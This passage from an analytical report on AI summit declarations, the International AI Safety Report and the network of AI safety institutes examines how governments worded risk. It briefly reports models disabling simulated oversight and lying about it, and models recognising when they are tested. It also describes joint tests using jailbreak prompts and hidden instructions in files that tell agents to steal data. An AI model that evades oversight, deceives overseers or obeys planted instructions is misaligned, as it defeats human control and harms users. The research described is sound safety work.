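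When panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat first look for consensus. If they can't find it, the chair decides. The panel then receives a near-final version, and members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A UK government press release cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, as an inspiration for these principles, but the two bodies differ greatly in who controls the wording. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence until the others agree to change it. By contrast, a country that dislikes a sentence in Bengio's report can ask for a footnote.

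A government that has approved every line of a climate summary can't easily dismiss it later. The AI report gives up this benefit, since no government has accepted any particular sentence in it about loss of control. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) carries a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported its development.

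The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested one intermediate option for a separate UN panel. An advisory council could revise a report's language, but each amendment would need a two-thirds majority. This would stop any single member from blocking a sentence, though two-thirds of the members could still rewrite one.

The AI report also has some ties to governments. Britain commissioned it, owns the copyright and provides part of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. The panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, includes France's national coordinator for AI and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Japan nominated a Sony executive, Germany the head of a research centre, and China again sent Yi Zeng. The UK government has stated that no government or company influenced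 the content of the 2025 edition. The published rules support that claim as far as formal power goes, but they also require the chair to seek agreement first, which gives nominees a chance to argue for softer wording.

Governments do not appear to have softened the successive editions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), first published that May, called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), listed the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" among the hypothesised outcomes. It added that loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

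The 2025 edition also gave an unusually clear account of how experts disagree about loss of control over the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and some thought the likelihood modest but the potential harm great enough to deserve attention. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes this account in full.

In their main summary of the subject, Bengio and colleagues reduced these views to two. Some experts find the scenarios implausible, and others find them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity". The summary doesn't separately mention the experts who expect loss of control, and it omits the time frame. This makes it slightly less informative, but the change may be simple editing, and nothing suggests that a government asked for it.

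The 2026 edition gives more specific evidence. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested. This matters for the plan that the smaller group made at Bletchley, because a model that behaves differently during testing can pass an evaluation and still be dangerous after release.

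The 2026 edition's panel had nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but no longer from the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US government had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. It is unclear whether it objected to the content or was simply withdrawing from international commitments. The Bletchley rules allowed the report to come out without the backing of the country where most of the leading developers are based, whereas under a consensus rule the US refusal could have stopped publication or forced changes.

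### Why so many governments accepted "catastrophic"

An independent chair's strong words are easy to explain, but the Declaration's are harder because 29 participants had to accept them. In the simple model, where random limits decide the wording, the strongest text that all 29 would accept averages 1/30 (about 0.03), which is close to an empty page. The Declaration was much plainer than the model predicts.

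A narrow agenda probably helped. Two months before the summit, Britain published five objectives, beginning with a shared understanding of frontier risks, and a week before it, the government released a discussion paper on those risks. Delegations more concerned about present harms raised them, and the Declaration includes a paragraph on them, but those delegations had little chance of changing the meeting's subject.

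The guest list is a weaker explanation. Britain chose whom to invite, and governments that found the subject fanciful could decline, so the most reluctant countries may not have attended. But Britain invited both the United States and China, which a host looking only for easy agreement would not have done.

The hedges made the sentence easy to accept, because even a minister who thinks the chances of harm are tiny would find it difficult to deny the "potential for" harm. They were also fair in November 2023, because the evidence was thin and experts disagreed.

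The lack of obligations probably mattered more. A country with a large AI industry could sign a text containing the word "catastrophic" without having to restrain any company.

It was also not very bold for governments to sign a text with a hedged reference to "catastrophic" harm, because people in the industry had already used stronger language. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement calling for action against "the risk of extinction from AI".

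Bletchley alone can't show which of these mattered most, because they all came together in one text. Some of them changed at Seoul.

### Leaders, ministers and companies at Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They widened the agenda beyond safety to include innovation and inclusivity.

The leaders' text is the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). It comes from the same ten countries and the European Union as the Bletchley statement on testing. Although the group was small, its declaration was not frank about risk. The leaders wrote of a "broad spectrum of opportunities and challenges" and a "broad range of risks", but did not mention severe or catastrophic harm, loss of control or thresholds. They endorsed cooperation between AI safety institutes, which led to the institutes' network, and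 noted the promises companies were making at the same summit.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Compared with the Bletchley list, Mexico and New Zealand were new, and Brazil, China and Ireland were missing, though the EU's signature covers Ireland in a way. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, reported that China took part in person and joined that day's safety discussions, but did not explain why China's name was absent from the statement.

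The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. One was that a model could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's potential "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also acknowledged the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment". This wording is considerably more specific than "issues of control", but "severe" is weaker than the earlier "catastrophic".

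The ministerial text describes the risk plainly despite its broad agenda, so a narrow agenda is not essential. China's absence doesn't explain the plainness, because the leaders' declaration also lacked China and was much softer, and China had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. A division of labour between leaders and ministers seems a more likely explanation. The leaders gave general support in nine paragraphs, and the ministers wrote that they wanted to focus on "actionable items", which required them to describe the risks in more detail.

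The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without suitable safeguards. For example, a threshold might be the point at which a model gives a novice substantial practical help in making a biological weapon. If governments agreed on such a threshold, they could measure models against it and say in advance what should happen when a model crossed it.

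The promise in the statement is weaker than the one in the press release. Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, announced that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". In the statement, ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, but they did not promise to adopt any.

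Sixteen companies made a firmer promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. The frameworks would set out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and how the companies would keep their models below that level. The UK government said that in the most extreme circumstances they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from trusted bodies, including their home governments "as appropriate".

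The 16 included Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, in a comment above its copy of the text, called this an encouraging sign for international governance. Zhipu.ai had made a promise about severe risks at a summit where the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement on the same subject.

The table applies the four questions on candour to the main texts of both summits and to the latest scientific report.

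| Text | Names loss of control or misalignment? | Severity | Present, likely or possible? | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | Partly: "issues of control" | "Catastrophic" | Possible | Cooperation; action "as appropriate" |
| Bletchley roundtable on loss of control: chair's summary | Yes | "Existential" | Not present; possible later | None; mentions a pause |
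| Bletchley testing statement: ten countries, the EU and ten companies | No | "Critical" | Possible | Plans for testing and shared methods |
| Seoul Declaration: ten countries and the EU | No | None | Unspecified "challenges", present and possible | Support for safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU | Yes: evading oversight, misalignment | "Severe" | Possible | Plan to identify thresholds |
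| Frontier AI Safety Commitments: 16 companies | The UK announcement gives misuse as its example | "Severe", "intolerable" | Possible | Publish frameworks; in extreme cases, do not develop or deploy |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*: independent writers | Yes | "Extinction" | Not present; experts divided on the future | None, by design |

None of the government texts combines "catastrophic", the strongest word for severity, with a firm commitment. That fits the idea that governments more easily sign a text containing the word when it doesn't commit them to anything, but there are too few texts to prove it. The ministers may also have chosen "severe" because a threshold for catastrophic risk would be much higher, and a model could do a great deal of harm before reaching it.

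### What became of the thresholds

Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* urged governments to follow up on their Seoul statement. Its first request was only that they agree on the need for international, standardised thresholds. But France had moved the focus from safety to the adoption of AI. The Paris declaration of February 2025, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, set no thresholds.

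The delay had scientific causes as well as political ones. A year after Paris, Bengio and colleagues still listed thresholds for loss of control among the gaps in the evidence. It was difficult to judge when a model was likely enough to undermine human control that safeguards should be mandatory. Even with agreed thresholds, evaluators might struggle to tell when a model had crossed one, because capabilities can interact in ways that nobody yet understands well.

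Some of the companies did more, though not always on time. Three days before the Paris summit, the UK government was still adding names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* criticised the Paris programme for including no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks by that date. A promise with a deadline is of limited use if nobody at the next meeting asks whether the signatories have kept it. According to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), civil society groups released their own tracker after the deadline passed.

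By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original 16, and 12 companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Ten of the 12 were original signatories. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, were not on METR's list. Most of the companies therefore kept the promise to publish, including nearly all the largest American developers.

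The number of companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but the frameworks' effectiveness in practice remained uncertain, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a release about the scientific report's November 2025 update. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can also loosen them. The largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to a Future of Life Institute assessment covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute, a campaign group, ranked Anthropic first, with a C+, and gave failing grades to two Seoul signatories, xAI and Mistral.

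## Paris, February 2025: the declaration the United States and United Kingdom did not sign

France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It named the event the AI Action Summit and invited far more people than Britain had. The governments' joint text barely mentioned grave risks, so no country had reason to reject it as alarmist. The United States and the United Kingdom still did not sign it, apparently for different reasons.

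France deliberately widened the discussion of AI beyond its risks, as the Foreign Ministry's May 2025 memo *L'intelligence artificielle* explains. The wider agenda also suited France because it was looking for investors. By the end of the summit, it had announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, according to CSIS.

### A text about access, energy and jobs

The text, which most people called a declaration, is titled the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. An article on the website of eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, took the word "statement" as a sign that France had deliberately lowered its ambitions.

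The French president's office released the six-paragraph *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on the second day. Its signatories set six priorities: wider access to AI, AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and better coordination of international governance. To pursue these priorities, nine governments had founded a platform for AI in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

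In the statement's three-sentence paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories wrote that reaping AI's benefits "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The paragraph's only promises are to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement, and information integrity mostly concerns disinformation and faked images.

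The statement scores close to zero on the four questions for judging candour. The signatories did not mention loss of control or misalignment, and used no word for severity. The only risk they treated as present was the risk to information, which they promised to keep addressing. The word "safe" appears twice, each time in a long list of good qualities that leaves its meaning unclear.

The Paris statement omits the word "catastrophic", which the Bletchley Declaration had used, and the plan that ministers made in Seoul to work on thresholds for severe risk. It also does not mention frontier AI, the AI safety institutes or the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition had come out shortly before the summit. The signatories did reaffirm their commitment to a separate scientific panel at the UN.

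French officials were willing to write some of what the joint statement omitted. In its memo, the foreign ministry mentions anticipating "the most extreme risks" alongside visible harms such as deepfakes and fraud, and calls for a resolutely ambitious approach to both. The reference to extreme risks is only a clause in a promotional leaflet, but it is plainer than anything in the joint statement.

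France settled the wording early. The 30 January draft that Transformer published is almost identical to the final text. A copy that EU officials circulated a week later, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differs in substance in only one sentence, about mapping existing work on AI governance. In the final version, as in the January draft, the signatories merely "take notes" of such work. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that the EU's member states had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February. Any significant change after that would probably have required asking 27 governments again.

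A British government source complained of language the UK could not amend and said the approach differed from Bletchley's, according to a summary of Reuters' reporting in PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025). So by the time leaders arrived, the procedure resembled open endorsement more than negotiation. A government could sign the text or decline, and the others would publish it either way.

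### Why the counts differ

The Élysée's first list of signatories had 73 entries. The first 58 were countries, but Estonia appeared twice, so the list named 57 countries. The rest included international organisations, research institutes, campaign groups and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A corrected list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) removed the second Estonia and added Cambodia. It kept only two organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 58 countries and 60 signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same 60 names. The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* also gave a total of 60, but counted the Vatican separately from the 57 other countries.

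CSIS and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* both gave a total of 61. That figure may have come from adding Cambodia to the first list without noticing that Estonia was listed twice. The total could also change, since the Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the Élysée had said more countries might sign. In May the French Foreign Ministry counted 64 countries and international organisations, presumably including some organisations from the first list.

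The best figure is therefore 58 countries, compared with 28 at Bletchley, but the increase in support was smaller than those totals suggest. Of the 36 countries on the Paris list that were not at Bletchley, 21 belong to the European Union, which had already backed the Bletchley Declaration as a bloc. The other 15 include Mexico, Norway, South Africa, Senegal and Thailand. The number of African countries rose from three to seven.

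Six Bletchley countries are missing from the Paris list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that several countries from the Bletchley process, besides the United States and the United Kingdom, had refused to sign. The list doesn't show whether a missing country refused, forgot or never sent anyone. Dozens of countries that took part in the summit also stayed off the list, and reporters didn't ask them why.

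### What the British government objected to

Lord Vallance, a science minister, said in answer to a parliamentary question on 26 February 2025 that the British government "agreed with much of" the statement but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Another minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same reasons for not signing, in nearly the same words, in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July.

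Twycross also pointed out that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. The word "sustainable" in the statement's title was therefore evidently not why Britain declined to sign it. The sustainability agreement created a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, which began with 91 partners, including ten countries, according to the French Ecology Ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

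The British complaint describes the text fairly. In the paragraph on governance, the signatories called for dialogue and "global reflection" and referred to work in other forums, without saying which body should do what. They did not mention national security. A footnote in the Élysée's version left little room for it by limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits.

But Britain had accepted a vague text nine months earlier, when it co-chaired the Seoul summit and signed the leaders' declaration. Like the Paris declaration, that text did not mention severe harm or loss of control. However, a government is more likely to sign a text it helped to write.

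Other British remarks suggest a different problem. A Downing Street spokesman said the statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Someone close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive" (reposted in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*). The government could have found the text both too weak on security and too restrictive for business, but a drafter would need to know which complaint mattered more.

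Nobody in the government publicly identified a sentence that Britain wanted to change. Vallance was also asked whether the government would suggest amendments, but the answer did not address this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

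### Did London follow Washington?

The two refusals became public together, so many people suspected a connection. Jeni Tennison of the nonprofit Connected by Data told Computer Weekly that it was unclear whether Britain objected to anything in the statement or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* attributed Britain's refusal to strategic alignment with the United States and to an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

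Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the leaked draft declaration contained little but platitudes. Bradley thought signing it would not be in the new US administration's interest and that, if so, Britain should "strongly consider also declining". The BBC reported that UKAI, a trade body, welcomed Britain's refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

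The British government denied any connection with the US decision. "This isn't about the US," Downing Street's spokesman said. Another minister, Alex Norris, was asked on Sky News whether Britain had sided with the new US administration. He said no, and that the government makes decisions "based on what's best for the British people", the Jersey Evening Post reported. The prime minister's spokesperson also told reporters they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to a Guardian report in the Irish Examiner, *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. That claim is hard to take literally, because Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) had reported the day before that the United States was unlikely to sign.

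The evidence for the suspicion is circumstantial. Britain wanted good relations with a president who had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and it had an obvious interest in not opposing Washington over a text it considered poor. But Britain joined the sustainability coalition even though the Trump administration reportedly disliked environmental language. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said publicly that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", a remark Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes.

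Both motives could have influenced the decision. A government that thought the statement was bad would have needed a reason to sign it, and American displeasure was a reason not to.

### What Vance said in public

The United States did not officially explain its refusal, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The nearest thing to an explanation is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave on the summit's second day.

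Vance began by saying, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", and said he would talk about opportunity instead. He made four main points (Vance, 2025, transcript of *Remarks*): American AI would remain the world's best, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and it should create jobs for American workers. He also attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection and warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments, evidently meaning China, whose vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting a few yards away.

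None of the four points was about the statement. Vance called for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it, so he did not reject international rules altogether.

In the speech, Vance also argued against listening to safety warnings from large companies. He said that the people who ask most aggressively for regulation are often those with an established position in the market, and that leaders should ask whom a safety rule would really benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can pay for lawyers and tests that a small one can't afford. But a risk can be real even if a company has a commercial motive for warning about it, and much of the pressure for a stronger statement came from researchers and nonprofits with no market position to protect. The companies mostly used the summit to present new products, according to CSIS, and none presented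 the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

### What reporters heard about the wording

Anonymous sources gave more specific reasons. According to a copy of a Times report on Storyfa, the United States pushed to remove language about inclusive and sustainable AI and international frameworks. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls a Times report from the first day that the United States had stipulated no references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off.

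The table compares these reported objections with the final text.

| Subject of the reported US objection | Source | In the final statement? |
|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" and "sustainable" | The Times, in Storyfa's copy | Yes, in the title |
| Environmental impact | The Times, as RUSI's commentary recounts it | Yes: a priority and an energy observatory |
| The United Nations | The Times, as RUSI's commentary recounts it | Yes: several UN texts and bodies |
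| International coordination | An official quoted by the Financial Times | Yes: a priority |
| Existential risk | The Times, as RUSI's commentary recounts it | No, nor in the 30 January draft |

If the reports are right, France accommodated only the American objection on existential risk. It had left the subject out by 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office. The reports do not show when the Americans made their demand, so the demand may have caused the omission or matched what France already wanted. France probably needed little persuading, since the French official in charge of the summit had already dismissed catastrophic risks.

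The change of government in the United States also complicates the case. Axios reported that the Biden administration had contributed to the draft, which the Trump administration inherited three weeks before the summit. Officials who had just removed diversity programmes at home could not easily sign a text that praised "the diversity of the AI ecosystem", whatever the phrase meant in context. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri, a French think tank, considered the American refusal predictable from the vocabulary alone but was surprised by the British one.

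Another French analysis, in Worldcrunch, went further and argued that the problem was the American worldview, not the declaration's wording. If so, no edit would have secured the signature. American officials reportedly asked for deletions, which suggests otherwise, since officials seldom edit a text they have already decided to reject. But they may have asked for changes they knew France would refuse.

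### Complaints from several directions

Safety advocates had criticized the statement before anyone signed it. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted "greater focus and urgency" on several topics because the technology was moving fast.

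Their complaint was partly about the event itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was there, described presentations on security threats in hotels around Paris and discussion of the *International AI Safety Report* in a back room. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, thezvi quotes Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, who compared the summit to a climate conference that courted the fossil fuel industry and produced an agreement that did not mention climate change.

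People who worried more about present harms were also dissatisfied. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the statement had no tools for holding companies accountable and did not build on earlier safety commitments. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit, told Transformer that he welcomed the energy observatory but wanted stronger efforts against systemic risks and harms to groups. France had apparently not weakened the language on catastrophic risk in exchange for stronger language on discrimination or jobs, and on jobs the signatories promised observatories.

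Britain's refusal to sign divided people who might have been expected to agree. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe AI. A RUSI commentary suggested the refusal could be a defence of what Britain had started at Bletchley.

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Richards (2025) welcomed Vance's remarks as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, however, had told Axios before the summit opened that weak international cooperation made AI more dangerous, because countries racing for an advantage could make choices that harmed everyone.

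The summit also had defenders. The eTrade for all article called the move from "speculative long-term risks" to innovation, jobs and the public good a "leap forward". Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that institutions and money mattered far more than the communiqué. The summit had produced the sustainability coalition and Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest with $400 million in initial funding.

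Those achievements didn't depend on the declaration's soft wording. Britain joined the coalition without signing the statement, and American companies and foundations put money into Current AI although their government stayed out. France could have had the same projects alongside a plainer warning, or with no joint statement at all.

### What the softer wording bought

The United States and the United Kingdom, two of the leading AI states, declined to sign the Paris declaration even though it had no plain language about grave risks left in it. Their refusal is therefore little evidence that governments with large AI industries are the ones that reject such language. It also doesn't show that the two countries would have signed a plainer text. The United States reportedly wanted existential risk left out, so a stronger warning might have given it one more reason to refuse.

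The case is better evidence that weakening a text does not guarantee more signatures. In the simple model of random limits, each government accepts any wording up to its own limit, so a weaker text can only gain signatures. Britain's explanation, taken at face value, contradicts that assumption, because the government found the text insufficient and so had a minimum as well as a maximum. If one government will sign any wording from 0 to 0.3 on the model's scale and another will sign any wording from 0.4 to 1, no text can satisfy both, and a host that softens the draft enough to get the first signature will lose the second.

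The American objections show the model's other weakness, which is that it uses only one scale. Deleting "catastrophic" will not win over a government that dislikes the words "inclusive" and "United Nations". France removed one source of disagreement but introduced several others when it widened the agenda from safety to equality, energy and global governance.

Euronews (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, claimed the statement's weakness "led countries not to sign". His claim fits Britain's official reason but not what reporters learned about the American reason. It also doesn't explain why 58 countries signed anyway.

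The opposing view is that getting 58 signatories justified a mild text. A government that already worries about AI loses little by signing one, and countries new to the summit series gain a place in it. In a crisis, the habit of meeting across a broad group of countries could matter more than one adjective. China signed at a summit where the American vice president warned the audience against dealing with it, and Zhang said that China was willing to work with other countries on AI security, according to PYMNTS. Seven countries, including Cambodia, Morocco and Rwanda, also announced their interest in joining the Global Partnership on AI, an existing group of 44 countries, according to the French Foreign Ministry. Australia signed too, and its Department of Industry said the statement built on Bletchley and Seoul.

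This argument is weaker because nothing shows that the soft wording was necessary. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which included the word "catastrophic", but not the Seoul ministers' statement, and then signed in Paris, so the strength of a warning is a poor guide to whether China will sign. All but six of the countries that signed at Bletchley also signed in Paris. None of the newcomers is on record as asking for milder language about risk, though a plainer statement might have put some of them off.

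Signing also committed governments to very little. The signatories' clearest joint commitment was to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, both of which UN members had already agreed to in the Global Digital Compact. After the summit, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits and working through existing bodies instead. That was a bad sign if a broad text is valuable mainly because it keeps governments meeting.

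### Refusal as a way of speaking

A country can convey more by refusing to sign a declaration than by signing it. CSIS observed that the news coverage was mostly about the two countries that had not signed, and few people will remember what any of the signatories thought about AI. In a speech the same day, Vance made clear that the United States wanted less regulation and less talk of safety.

Britain's message was much harder to interpret. Observers variously took its refusal to sign as a defence of AI safety, a betrayal of it, a favour to business or a gesture towards Washington. At the UN, a delegation that votes against a resolution often gives an "explanation of vote". Britain could have published something similar in Paris, such as the paragraph on national security that it would have accepted. The declaration would not have lost any signatures, because Britain was not signing anyway,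 and other governments would have had a plainer text to support.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded instead that advocates should stop trying to bring large summits back to the Bletchley agenda. He argued that combining AI acceleration, extreme risks and social harms in one meeting would cause confusion and weaken the results on all three. Safety and security needed their own channels, where technical experts could focus narrowly on the most advanced models. The Trump administration might accept such work more easily because it would not require broad regulation of the economy. One place to do it was the network of AI safety institutes, which the United States chaired at the time. The administration reportedly did not want the words "existential risk" in a joint statement, but it might still let its scientists test models for dangerous abilities.

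## The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Many governments therefore already had another way to work together when they failed to agree on a declaration in Paris. Scientists and officials who know the subject write the network's texts, which attract far less attention than a summit declaration.

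The network's joint statement on risk is milder than the Bletchley Declaration, even though the network seems well placed to speak plainly. The network's tests have been more informative than the statement, but they have mostly covered less serious dangers than loss of control or biological weapons.

### Ten members and no published voting rule

The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network built on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit. Germany and Italy had signed that statement and were potential members, but the US government announced in September 2024 that Kenya would take the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy were still represented through the EU. China was not included, although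 it had attended the Bletchley summit, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*.

The US institute, part of the standards agency NIST, became the network's first chair. All ten members agreed to a mission statement before their San Francisco meeting, according to NIST's *Fact Sheet* (2024) on the launch. They left governance and structure for discussion at the meeting, and the network does not appear to have published a voting rule since.

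The network's later texts suggest that it works by consensus but handles disagreement differently from a summit. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members published eight points of consensus and five open questions, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. One of the questions was how flexible the templates for test reports should be. The institutes stated what they disagreed about, though not who disagreed, whereas a summit host might have deleted the subject or used a vaguer word.

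The institutes call themselves technical organisations in their *Mission Statement* (2024), but they are not independent of their governments. The US institute belongs to the Department of Commerce, and an office of the European Commission represents the EU. Even so, their joint texts commit governments to very little. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) says that members "retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt" risk assessments, so an institute can endorse a method that its own government never uses.

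### A statement about method

In this joint statement, published as the San Francisco meeting opened, the institutes wrote that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Some of these words set practical requirements. An actionable assessment leads to a decision, for example by comparing a model's results with a level of risk already judged unacceptable. A reproducible assessment is documented well enough for outsiders to repeat it.

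The statement does little better than the Paris declaration on the four questions for judging candour. The members did not mention loss of control or misalignment, and they mentioned severity only as one way of choosing which risks to assess first. They committed to building a shared scientific basis for risk assessment, which "may involve" assessing risks jointly.

At Bletchley, 28 countries including China had accepted the word "catastrophic". The institutes were a smaller, more expert group without China, yet their statement was mildly worded. The later change of policy in Washington can't explain this, because the Biden administration was still in office. The statement was most likely mild because it described how to assess risks rather than what the risks are. Like the Bletchley statement on testing, it also referred back to the Declaration, which already contained the warning.

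The network's first research money also went to less extreme risks. Governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for work on synthetic content, such as faked images used for fraud or sexual abuse. On the same occasion, the US government announced a taskforce on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber dangers, but every agency in it was American. The UK institute had already done its own tests of models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities and for autonomy, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Governments may be reluctant to share such results, even with friendly governments.

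### Numbers instead of adjectives

A test result can show a danger even if governments don't agree on how to describe it. Suppose ten institutes gave a model the same task 100 times and reported that it switched off its monitoring software in 12 of the runs. A government that thinks loss of control is likely and one that thinks it is fanciful could both accept that report, because neither would have to call the result "catastrophic".

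The network began with a trial run in October and November 2024, when the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three standard sets of questions, one of them in fourteen languages. According to NIST, the institutes knew that some of the questions were probably too easy to be very informative, but they mainly wanted to learn how to test together. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

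Singapore then led a test of whether models' safeguards hold in different languages, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or for private information, and others were designed to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The safeguards against attempts to trick the models were the weakest, especially outside English.

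The next test concerned AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. The network published it in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). As Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that nobody came to harm. The tasks were of three kinds:

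- The user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport.
- The user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money.
- The request was harmless but easy to handle badly. For example, one of the tweets that the user wanted to post contained a password.

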